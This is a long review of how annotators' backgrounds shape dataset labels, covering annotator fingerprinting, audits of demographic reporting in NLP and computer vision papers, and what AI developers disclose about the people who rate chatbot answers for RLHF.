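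Scheuerman and colleagues describe wide gaps between workers' perspectives and clients' expectations, which they trace to a network of people, including the worker, who each have a position. They propose an approach called "positional (il)legibility", which is based on the idea that anyone who classifies people does so from a position. They contrast it with "positivist" bias mitigation, which treats identity as a fact with one correct label and the worker's perspective as contamination. For the photographs of formal dress, a positivist check would count the labels that differ from the reference label. Under positional (il)legibility, the client would presumably try to make clear whose idea of formality each label follows.

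The people who design the labelling categories also influence the labels. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) studies the technology workers who shape identity concepts in computer vision. If an engineer decides that a product needs two genders and seven ethnicities, annotators can choose only from those options.

### Categories that change meaning between countries

Dataset developers rarely defend the categories they choose. In *How We’ve Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined how image databases for facial analysis define race and gender. Miceli and colleagues cite their observation that the databases generally present these categories as indisputable. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reports that computer vision researchers define racial categories loosely or not at all. One common set is East Asian, South Asian, White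 and Black, which researchers drew partly from the US Census and partly from how different the groups look.

The list of ethnicities in Sofia shows what can go wrong when American categories are used outside the United States. "Afroamerican" combines ancestry with nationality, yet it was the only entry an annotator could plausibly have used for a Nigerian or a Black Bulgarian.

A requester who asks annotators about themselves faces the same difficulty. A woman in Germany whose parents came from Turkey has no obvious place among the four categories. If she ticks "White", the form does not record a background that may affect how she reads a comment about immigrants. Local categories would describe her better, but then the requester could not compare her group directly with groups in other countries.

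*One Label, One Billion Faces* reports a dispute over whether to use racial categories. Some scholars recommend replacing them, while others argue that researchers cannot ignore race, because people suffer or benefit from the race that others believe them to be. If the latter are right, an annotator's experience of racism may depend less on the race she reports than on the race strangers assume she is, which few forms would record.

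### Why attributes cannot simply be added up

A demographic table usually lists age, gender and ethnicity in separate columns. An analyst who estimates one effect for each column and adds them up assumes that being older, for example, shifts everyone's labels by the same amount. But in the hate speech data that Maurer and colleagues analysed, age had opposite effects among conservatives and liberals. Scholars of intersectionality, the study of how social identities interact, would expect such results. Arzberger and colleagues draw on this scholarship to argue that a person's identities combine differently in different situations.

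An analyst can examine combinations of demographic categories, but the groups quickly become very small. The 30 groups in DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, had about 21 raters each, and splitting each group by four levels of education would make 120 groups of about five.

Cambo and Gergle (2022) encountered this problem in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, when they used a well-known dataset of toxicity ratings for comments by Wikipedia editors. The average comment had 5.57 ratings from men and 2.97 from women, and 85 per cent of the annotators were between 18 and 45. Combined groups, such as women aged 45 to 60, were much smaller than groups defined by gender or age alone.

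Members of a demographic group also do not necessarily share a view. Cambo and Gergle cite an earlier study of toxicity labels in which women agreed with one another less than men did. In the same study, some models trained only on women's labels made predictions closer to men's labels than to women's. A requester who balances annotators by gender therefore cannot assume that the resulting model will represent men and women equally well.

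### Positionality statements by dataset teams

Because clients and developers strongly influence labels, a dataset team could publish a positionality statement about itself. But Savolainen and colleagues objected in *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023) that authors' positions limit what they can see of themselves, and the same would be true of the team. For example, a team that has never thought of its standards of politeness as American will not list them among its influences.

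The objection applies most strongly to claims about influence, such as "our backgrounds made us cautious about religion". It applies much less to facts that a team can report without self-knowledge, such as that everyone who wrote the guidelines lived in the United States, that none of them spoke the language of the comments at home, or that a manager overruled the annotators on a certain kind of item. Most of what Miceli and colleagues want documented is of this sort, and readers can check some of it or draw their own conclusions.

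Readers who know facts about the team must still guess how those facts affected the labels. If the main author of the guidelines is a Catholic from Ohio, for example, readers still don't know what she would call toxic. Arzberger and colleagues, citing the political scientists Soedirgo and Glas, complain that researchers too often reduce positionality to identity checklists or static declarations. A team writes its statement once for a whole dataset, although different parts of its members' backgrounds may matter for different items. A statement about the team also cannot replace information about the annotators.

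Cambo and Gergle suggest a less introspective way for data scientists to examine their own positions. Cambo labelled 97 of the Wikipedia comments, using the annotators' original instructions, to compare the results with theirs. The sample ranged from comments the annotators agreed on to comments that sharply divided them. Many were fragments of longer quarrels, so Cambo had to guess which editor was right before deciding whether a comment was toxic. Annotators would have had to make the same guess, and the dataset does not record how they made it.

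### Annotator fingerprinting

Cambo and Gergle developed annotator fingerprinting, which infers annotators' positions from how they label. It needs each annotator's individual labels and a code number for each annotator, but no demographic information.

The difficulty is that most annotators have hardly any items in common. In the Wikipedia dataset, a typical annotator rated only a few hundred of about 160,000 comments, so two annotators picked at random would share about one. Fingerprinting therefore compares how they label similar comments:

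1. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, scores every comment on 13 topics.
2. For each annotator, the data scientist sorts the comments by the label that person gave them, on a scale from −2 ("very toxic") to +2 ("very healthy").
3. Adding up the topic scores under each label produces a table with 13 rows and five columns. This is the annotator's fingerprint.
4. The data scientist writes each table out as a single row of 65 numbers and calculates how similar any two rows are.
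5. A clustering program looks for groups of annotators with similar fingerprints. Cambo and Gergle call this last step position mining.

The measure in the fourth step is cosine similarity. For two rows of numbers, *a* and *b*, it is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means two fingerprints have the same proportions, and 0 means they do not overlap.

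In a small example, each comment is scored on two topics, family and insults, and annotators label it "toxic" or "not toxic". Annotator A labels the comment about the aunties (family 0.8, insults 0.2) "not toxic" and a second comment (family 0.1, insults 0.9) "toxic". Annotators B and C instead label two other comments, a joke about uncles (family 0.9, insults 0.1) and an angry rant (family 0.2, insults 0.8). B labels only the rant "toxic", while C labels both "toxic".

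| Annotator | Family, toxic | Family, not toxic | Insults, toxic | Insults, not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The similarity between A and B is 0.99, which makes them near neighbours although they have never labelled the same comment. The similarity between A and C is 0.53.

In the Wikipedia data, Cambo and Gergle found one cluster of 1,730 annotators and another of 900, while more than a quarter belonged to neither. The larger cluster tended to object to profanity and graphic language, even from editors who were trying to improve an article. In one comment, an editor told another to shut up and called them a racist during a dispute about acupuncture. The larger cluster rated it −2 and the smaller one +1. Cambo and Gergle suggest, though they are not certain, that the larger cluster may care more about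 decorum, which a demographic form would not record.

They compared these clusters with demographic groups using the silhouette score, which measures how well groups hold together:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here *a* is an annotator's average distance from members of the same group, and *b* is the average distance from members of the nearest other group. The average score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The two clusters scored 0.37, while every demographic grouping scored below 0.02.

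The comparison favours the clusters, because the program searches for compact groups and can leave out people who fit nowhere, while age and gender groups have to include everyone. A fairer test would compare how well each grouping predicts labels on comments not used to form the clusters. Still, scores below 0.02 mean that the demographic groups hardly differed in their fingerprints, which fits the small demographic effects in other toxicity datasets.

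Fingerprints also leave things out. A topic model registers which words appear together but not tone, so a fond joke about aunties and a contemptuous one may look the same. Two people with the same opinions may also have very different fingerprints if one of them avoids the ends of the scale. Clustering also doesn't show why annotators label alike. If the annotators in one cluster regularly mark African American English as toxic, a developer can give their labels less weight and document the decision, as Cambo and Gergle propose, but can't tell from the cluster alone whom to recruit next time.

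Arzberger and colleagues argue that inferring workers' positions from their behaviour reduces them to objects of prediction and gives them no say in how others interpret them. In their own study, they instead asked 30 crowd workers to describe their social identities and then judge the fairness of short texts. For each judgement, the workers marked the words that had influenced them, chose the parts of their background that had felt relevant, and briefly explained the connection. In many of the explanations, workers combined several identities or admitted how little they could know about someone else's situation.

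The questions also made workers deliberate more slowly, and some changed their minds. As in the experiment by Munir and colleagues, asking annotators to reflect may therefore change the labels they give. Some workers found the reflection emotionally exposing, and the extra time is hard to reconcile with crowdwork platforms, which reward speed.

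## How often papers report who the annotators were

Few papers report even their annotators' ages and genders, although these details leave out much of what shapes the labels. In language-processing research from 2022 to 2025, authors stated annotators' ages for about 7 per cent of annotation tasks and their genders for about 8 per cent, up from around 1 per cent for each in the previous four years. Authors are far more likely to state how they recruited annotators and how many items the annotators labelled.

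The figures come from an audit, in which a team samples published papers and checks each one against a list of questions. Writers often cite two early audits as evidence that papers leave out annotators' backgrounds, but neither team's list included a question about them.

### Early audits of who did the labelling

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers, most of them about software that classifies Twitter posts. Seventy-four of the papers used new labels obtained from people. Five students read each paper independently, then met the team leader to settle their disagreements.

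The team checked whether authors followed good labelling practice, such as training the labellers and having several people label the same item. Of the 74 papers, 18 gave no information about who did the labelling, 33 did not state how many people took part, and 63 did not mention training. In 37 papers, the authors stated that several people had labelled the same items, and 26 of those gave a figure for agreement between labellers. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers mentioned the workers' pay.

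Geiger and colleagues classified labellers by type of worker (the paper's authors, crowdworkers, experts or others). They considered a question about labellers' demographics but left it out, remarking that each extra question made the work harder for their students. Labellers' backgrounds came up only indirectly. Two of the crowdwork papers mentioned restricting the task to workers in certain places, and students who labelled tweets in a mixture of English and Hindi counted as experts because they were fluent in both. The team also scored each paper from 0 to 1 by how much of the relevant information it contained. The average was 0.44, and a paper could score 1 without mentioning anyone's age, gender or ethnicity.

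A year later, *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 200 papers from the biomedical, physical and social sciences and the humanities, published between 2013 and 2018. Forty-five appeared to involve new human labels, and 19 of those (42 per cent) gave no information about who made the labels. The questions again covered pay, training, instructions and agreement, but not social identity.

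In the 2021 audit, 58 of the 103 papers that relied on human labels used only labels that someone else had collected earlier. Readers of those papers have to look for a description of the annotators in the original publication. If it doesn't include one, everyone who reuses the dataset lacks that information too.

This information is also hard to find when papers do include it. All the student readers initially agreed on only 43.5 per cent of papers when asked who had done the labelling. Geiger and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because some readers overlooked a passage that others noticed.

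### Computer vision datasets

For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna looked for annotator demographics in 114 publications describing 113 image and video datasets, dated between 1994 and 2020. They chose the 13 most heavily cited datasets in the field and drew the other 100 from a list of several hundred.

Human annotators had worked on the datasets in 63 of the publications. Forty of those described the annotators in some way, for example as Mechanical Turk workers or students. Only five of the 63, or 8 per cent, gave any demographic information, mostly age and gender. Two of the five also gave ethnicity, including the Child Affective Facial Expression set, a collection of photographs of children's faces. Its two-sentence description of the annotators lists 100 undergraduates at Rutgers University's Newark campus, half of them men and half women, with an average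 age of 21.2. Of these, 17 per cent were African American, 27 per cent Asian, 30 per cent White and 17 per cent Latino.

Dataset authors were much more willing to describe the people in the pictures than to describe the annotators. Of 100 datasets with images of people, 41 documented those people's demographic mix. Scheuerman and colleagues found that authors valued this diversity mostly for technical reasons, because a model trained on varied faces works on more faces. Authors could also be very precise about equipment; for example, one team specified the 15 cameras and 18 flashes it had used for a face dataset.

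Half of these datasets date from 2011 or earlier, so the 8 per cent figure reflects past practice more than current practice. The three researchers also divided the coding among themselves and checked only a small sample of one another's work, so they may have missed some passages. Annotators' backgrounds also matter less for some tasks than for others, since people who disagree about whether a face is beautiful may still draw the same box around a bus. Four of the five datasets with demographic information concern faces, so a few authors may have reported it because they thought it relevant.

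### Language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit to date, covering 1,603 papers from the main conferences and the journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading society for language-processing research. The researchers counted annotation tasks rather than papers, because one paper may involve several groups of annotators doing different jobs, and found 2,667. For example, a paper in which paid crowdworkers wrote summaries and students then rated them contributed two tasks.

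The team recorded up to 26 details for each task. They compared tasks from before and after 2022, when ACL introduced a checklist for authors. Reporting had already begun to improve before then. The table shows the share of tasks for which the paper stated each detail.

| Detail about the annotators | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
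| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Education or field of study | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Proficiency in the language of the task | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether they were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| How the researchers recruited them | 86.9% | 91.7% |

Authors reported annotators' ages for six tasks in the earlier period and 138 in the later one, a rise far too large to be due to chance. The small increase for country of residence could be due to chance. Political orientation was reported only 15 times in eight years. The education figures are much too high because of a rule the team used in coding them.

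The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues had no category for ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The coders used ethnicity only to infer language, counting annotators as native speakers if a paper gave their ethnicity and it matched the language of the task. The audit therefore cannot show how often authors report ethnicity, although Goyal and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues both found that some ethnic groups disagreed about particular comments or images.

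Crowdworkers' share of annotation tasks fell from 47 per cent before 2022 to 25 per cent afterwards, while the share done by students, hired assistants, specialists and other named groups rose from 32 to 53 per cent. Authors did the annotation themselves for about a tenth of the later tasks, so readers know those annotators' names and universities even if the paper has no demographic table.

About half of the tasks involved people judging a model's output, for instance by rating the fluency of machine translations. Authors described these annotators less fully than those who helped to build a dataset, even though such ratings are often the main evidence that a new model works. Authors were also less likely to state how they had recruited these annotators or whether they had paid them.

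### What a full description can reveal

As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues about online attacks in social media from Singapore. Haber's team hired 14 annotators through the freelancing website Upwork and trained them to label 15,000 comments. Ten annotators were women and four were men. Eight were aged 18 to 29 and six were 30 to 39. They described their ethnicity in their own words, and their answers included Malay, Chinese, Javanese and Gorontalo.

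Eleven of the 14 annotators were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to answer. All of them lived mainly in their own countries, so at least 13 of the people who labelled these comments from Singapore were neither Singaporean nor based mainly there. They may still have done the job well, since 12 were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian and the guidelines were extensive. But they could have missed local slang or references to local politics, and a researcher who wants to reuse the labels knows to check for this. If the paper had mentioned only "14 trained annotators", most readers would probably have assumed that the annotators came from Singapore.

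Most papers that count as reporting gender or age will be less informative, because the audit required only overall figures for the group. Readers can see from such figures who was missing, but a researcher also needs each annotator's labels and attributes to test whether women and men labelled the comments differently. Authors usually don't describe any way of preserving disagreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors kept the spread of answers, instead of reducing it to one label, in only 14 of 2,667 tasks.

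### How reliable the figures are

The education figures of 22.2 and 47.0 per cent are inflated because the coding instructions counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as highly expert. The reasoning was that nobody calls people experts without having looked at their qualifications. A paper that mentioned only "trained linguists" would therefore count, even if it gave no degree or level of study.

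The published counts make it possible to estimate how much this matters. There were 170 tasks with education reported in the earlier period, and 147 tasks with highly expert annotators. If the coding followed the rule every time, all 147 are among the 170, and only 23 tasks qualified in any other way:

(170 − 147) / 766 = 3.0 per cent

For the later period, the same calculation gives:

(894 − 708) / 1,901 = 9.8 per cent

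Some of the papers with expert annotators must have stated their education properly, so the true figures lie between these and the published ones. For 2022 to 2025, the range is 9.8 to 47.0 per cent. Most of the apparent rise comes from the growing use of experts, whose share of tasks went from 19 to 37 per cent.

The team also coded residence generously, accepting indirect clues such as a remark that the annotators taught at an American university. In an example written to guide the coding, the team counted a filter restricting a Mechanical Turk task to workers in certain countries as reporting residence. Some of the 14.7 per cent are therefore papers that state who was allowed to take part, which the researchers had to decide anyway when they posted the task.

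Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read all 1,603 papers and fill in a form for each. To check the model, 12 researchers and students coded 41 other papers by hand. At least two people read each of these papers and discussed any differences. The model matched their final answers 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as two people working separately had matched each other (79.2 per cent).

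The model was more accurate on simple facts. It differed from the human coders on two of 64 tasks when judging whether a paper gave annotators' ages. That 3 per cent error rate matters because age reporting is rare, at 7.3 per cent. But if the model often reported ages that were not there, it should have done so in the older papers too, and it found ages in only 0.8 per cent of those tasks, so the increase is probably real. The figure for political orientation is less certain because none of the hand-coded papers reported it, so the team could not test whether the model would recognise it.

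The choice of papers probably makes reporting look better than it is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, including "annotator", "human evaluation" and "Mechanical Turk". Authors who mention annotation in an abstract probably care more about it than those who leave it to an appendix, and the team accepts that its reporting rates may be too high for this reason.

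They compared the result with a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same conferences and years, of which 1,085 involved human annotation. Where the two samples differed by a statistically significant amount, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, and neither sample had consistently better reporting. A gap of that size makes little difference to the figure for recruitment, which about nine in ten papers report, but it could be larger than the entire share of papers that report country of origin. The audit supports the conclusion that demographic reporting is rare but rising, though not a precise rate for the whole field.

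### Papers on subjective topics

Low overall reporting rates might be harmless if the papers that omit annotators' demographics were about topics such as grammar, where annotators' backgrounds may have little effect. The audit groups together topics where backgrounds are more likely to matter, including hate speech, bias, political stance, sentiment and humour. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that papers on these topics report demographics "somewhat more often" than others.

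The counts set a limit on how much more often. The category contains 543 tasks, while authors reported annotators' gender for 165 tasks on all topics together. Even if every one of the 165 were on a subjective topic, the rate would be:

165 / 543 = 30 per cent

For at least 70 per cent of the tasks on hate speech, humour and similar topics, the authors did not state the annotators' gender. The figure is at least 73 per cent for age, 89 per cent for country of origin and 97 per cent for political orientation. The real figures must be higher, since some of the papers that did report these details were on other topics.

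Other differences were small. Authors mentioned training for about 20 per cent of the subjective tasks and 18 per cent of the rest. For subjective tasks, they stated more often whether annotators were native speakers, but still in fewer than 35 per cent of papers. They also used crowdworkers more and did less of the annotation themselves. Among crowdworker tasks, 72 per cent of the subjective ones involved some check on the results, such as removing careless workers, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. Authors writing about contested topics thus seem to pay more attention to whether annotators are careful, but only a little more to who they are.

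Kunilovskaya and colleagues also conclude that papers on subjective topics are no better reported overall. They base this on a score for each task:

score = applicable details reported / all applicable details

The comparison is harder on subjective papers because the auditors scored only those papers on five additional demographic details: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. Suppose a paper reports eight of the 16 other details that apply to its task. If the task concerns grammar, the paper scores 8/16, or 0.50. If the task concerns hate speech and the paper reports no demographics, it scores 8/21, or 0.38, for the same description. Similar average scores could therefore mean that subjective papers report somewhat more than others but still fall short of what the auditors think their topic requires.

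A paper's topic is also only a rough guide to whether its annotators' backgrounds matter. Haber and colleagues studied online attacks, but they told annotators to follow guidelines and set aside their own beliefs, which should reduce the influence of identity. Asking people which of two poems they prefer is a way of collecting personal opinions, but the auditors would probably class such a paper as text generation. Comparing descriptive with prescriptive annotation would be most useful, but the auditors did not record which each requester had asked for.

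### Widely used benchmarks

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, looked at 16 prominent resources rather than averaging over thousands of papers, which gives equal weight to a famous dataset and a forgotten one. They used documentation accessed in April 2026. Eleven of the resources were text benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. The other five were large collections of captioned images.

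Two reviewers read the published papers, dataset pages and code repositories for each of the 16 resources and scored the documentation from 0 to 2 on each of six subjects. A score of 1 meant that the documentation mentioned the subject, and 2 meant that it included something users could inspect, such as a data field. For information about annotators, nine resources scored 1, seven scored 0, and none scored 2. All 16 scored 2 for stating where their content came from, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or school examinations.

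The nine did not necessarily report demographics, because a resource could earn its mark by mentioning any one of several things, including annotators' expertise, country, pay or recruitment, or the checks on their work. It could even earn the mark by stating that no people had annotated the data. None of the 16 received two marks, which is more informative because it means that no resource supplied any information about its annotators in a form that users could examine alongside the data.

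Knowing who the annotators were can matter even for benchmarks with right answers, because somebody decides how to write the answer down. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and rewrote them with a different spelling, date format or time format. Under the test's strictest official scoring method, all of the original answers counted as correct, but only a third of the rewritten ones did. The sample was small, and a benchmark's writing conventions may come from its source texts as much as from its annotators. Still, a user who knew that the answer writers were all American would have a reason to check how the scoring treats British dates.

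### "Not reported" and "not collected"

All these audits measure what authors published. When a paper does not state the annotators' ages, the researchers may never have asked, the annotators may have declined to answer, or the researchers may have collected the ages without releasing them. The ages may also be in a file released with the dataset, where someone reading only the paper would not see them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against treating missing information as proof that something did not happen.

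Their own method does not distinguish these cases. The form allowed only "yes" or "no" for each demographic attribute, and "no" meant that the paper did not give the figures. Authors who wrote "we did not ask annotators for their age, to protect their privacy" would receive the same "no" as authors who never mentioned age, although only the first group explained why the figures were missing.

The 2020 audit of Twitter papers suggests that researchers rarely report what they did not do. Geiger and colleagues checked whether more than one person had labelled each item, and counted papers with no information separately from those with an explicit "no". Of the 74 papers, 34 gave no information and only three stated that there had been no overlap. The team thought it likely that many of the 34 had not had items labelled twice, since researchers who do this usually mention it. It is riskier to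 assume that researchers who don't report annotators' demographics didn't collect them, because they have reasons to withhold this information, such as privacy, that do not apply to a routine quality check.

These audits can't show how many requesters collect demographic information. A survey of authors could provide an estimate, but only if they replied. Belz and colleagues tried in 2023 to establish whether earlier human evaluations could be repeated, and their paper's title lists "unresponsive authors" as one of the obstacles.

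For an existing dataset, a requester who kept the annotators' answers to a recruitment form could still publish a summary of them, if the annotators' consent allows it. If nobody asked the annotators about their identity, the information is probably lost, because a requester usually knows crowdworkers only by an ID number and may be unable to reach them years later.

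## Who rates chatbot answers, and what companies disclose

In 2022 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a demographic summary of people who had rated or tested their language models. In *Decoding Alignment*, an audit of developers' public documents, Chalkidis (2025) found no such summary for later GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Surveys give some information about data workers in general, but outsiders know almost nothing about who rated a particular chatbot's answers.

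### How preference data trains a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and then to follow instructions. The next stage usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards answers that people prefer:

1. A rater reads a request and two or more answers that the model has produced.
2. The rater picks the best answer or ranks them all. Developers call the results preference data.
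3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to stop her aunties asking when she will marry. Answer A tells her to say it is none of their business, and answer B suggests a joke that changes the subject. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It gives each answer only one score, so the scores cannot show that the raters who chose B mostly came from large, close families.

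In the fourth step, developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. In theory the result is:

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give A 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1, a common value in research. Real training only approximates this, but it can turn a modest majority among raters into almost uniform behaviour in the chatbot. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites a related finding that training on merged preferences rewards a model equally for decisive choices whether or not the raters agreed.

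How much raters' backgrounds should matter depends on why the developer asks for their ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority over how the chatbot should behave. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, their task resembles prescriptive annotation, and the designers' backgrounds matter more. If raters have authority, the developer needs to explain why these people have it and others do not.

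### What early papers disclosed

OpenAI described its raters as early as 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported a voluntary, anonymous survey of 21 labellers, who were more often White and American than any other ethnicity or nationality. The researchers argued that as tasks become more contentious, the labellers should include members of the groups that the model will affect.

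Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had hired about 40 of them through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 answered a demographic survey. Among the respondents, men and women were almost equally represented, about three quarters were under 35, about 90 per cent had a degree, and 17 per cent were American.

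Chalkidis reports that 53 per cent of these labellers were based in Southeast Asia, but the figure in the original survey describes ethnicity. Ten of the 19 contractors who answered described themselves as Southeast Asian. The other 21 did not answer, so the share among all 40 could be from 25 to 78 per cent.

OpenAI's screening probably also narrowed the range of opinion, because the company selected applicants partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and which answers were better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, which included the researchers themselves, rather than with human values in general.

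Anthropic gave its raters more freedom than OpenAI did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company let crowdworkers use their common sense to define "helpful" and "harmless", and did not remove workers for disagreeing with others. All the workers were in the United States. According to Chalkidis's summary, 68 per cent were White, 10 per cent identified as LGBTQ+, and more than 70 per cent had a degree. Because the instructions left so much to the workers' judgement, their backgrounds could influence the data more than those of OpenAI's contractors could.

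Demographic figures can misdescribe a dataset when a few workers produce most of it. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful answers, and compared their demographics with census figures. Of the workers, 79 per cent were White, against 75.8 per cent of the population, and 66 per cent had at least a college degree, against 32.9 per cent. These figures counted every worker equally, but about 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks.

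Google published similar figures in Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues' *LaMDA* (2022), a paper about an early chatbot. Of the 116 people who labelled its answers for safety, 37 per cent were female. Thoppilan and colleagues conceded that their crowdworkers included too many people aged 25 to 34 and might not reflect the chatbot's users. To protect privacy, they removed identifying details from the survey of volunteers who talked to the chatbot, so people who took part in several sessions were counted more than once.

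### What companies disclose now

Chalkidis found no further information about how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and later models. In its Claude 3 documents, Anthropic says that it works with several "data work platforms" that engage and manage workers, and it lists the tasks the workers do. The Claude 4 documents contain a similar statement. In its report on the first Gemini model, Google says that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it does not make clear whether these included preference data. None of these passages gives the raters' number, location or backgrounds.

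The audit ends with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Papers from 2026 suggest that disclosure has not improved much. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, technical reports often omit some or all of developers' reasons for choosing and combining raters' judgements. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* adds that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, some of them the developer's own staff.

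The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but 55 of the questions were new and some others had become stricter.

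Twelve questions concern how a company acquired its data. One covers how the main groups of data workers are paid, where they are located and what protections they have. It does not cover age, gender, ethnicity or language, so a company could get a perfect score without describing its raters' identities.

Wan and colleagues' paper gives companies' totals for the 12 data questions but not every individual answer. IBM met all 12, including the one on data workers, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. OpenAI met one, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each, but the totals do not show which ones. A company may also earn credit on data labour without describing any raters, as several did in the 2024 edition by stating that they used none.

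Some smaller projects publish more about how they recruit. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, explains that its preference annotators were consortium members and outside workers recruited through a contractor, which the consortium chose by competitive tender. Applicants had to complete sample tasks, such as rating answers from 1 to 5 for factual correctness, safety and fairness. Readers can learn from this how the project tested skill, but not whose views the annotators brought.

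### What surveys of data workers add

The best recent information on American raters comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, a local branch of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union released the report on 30 September.

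Of the workers who gave their gender, 52 per cent were women, 39 per cent men and 6 per cent genderqueer or nonbinary. Of those who gave their ethnicity, 80 per cent were White, 10 per cent Hispanic or Latino, 9 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander and 8 per cent Black. Thirty-four per cent of respondents reported a disability, and some told interviewers that they could only do remote work with flexible hours. The median wage was $15 an hour.

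These percentages may not hold for American data workers as a whole. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and passed it through worker networks, so people with grievances or union contacts were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and did many different jobs, including rating search results and moderating content. The published percentages do not separate out the people who rated chatbot answers.

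Work on one company's products can pass through several employers. Many respondents worked on Google products through the contractor GlobalLogic, which used at least seven staffing firms. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites press reports that GlobalLogic workers were improving Google's Gemini models. It also describes a January 2026 strike at a Dublin firm whose work for Meta includes AI training.

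WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that, in a survey of more than 5,000 people on European platforms, many data workers were highly educated, and they were often migrants or people with caring responsibilities. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers study their own workplaces, has published accounts from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and elsewhere. Both sources show that the workforce is more varied than the 2022 summaries suggest, but neither can be used to link a group of workers to a particular model's preference data.

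Researchers sometimes use such general figures in place of data on their own raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) did not collect its raters' demographics and instead reported figures from a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, in which 75 per cent of workers were in the United States and 16 per cent in India. Those figures describe the whole platform seven years earlier, and the few people who take a particular task may be quite different.

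### Preference datasets that record who the raters are

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere released in 2024, links each preference to a description of the person who expressed it. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, who first filled in a survey about their backgrounds and values. Each person then talked with several chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Some conversations could be on any subject, while others had to concern the person's values or a controversial topic. Researchers can therefore check, for example, whether religious and non-religious participants preferred different answers about abortion.

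The preference data that Anthropic released in 2022 contains about 160,000 comparisons, which cannot be broken down by annotator demographics. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that the comparisons have no demographic information attached.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes PRISM as an effort to recruit from 33 underrepresented countries, but *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, criticises it as heavily Western and too small to train a separate version of a model for each country. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a dataset may include many countries but only a few people from most of them.

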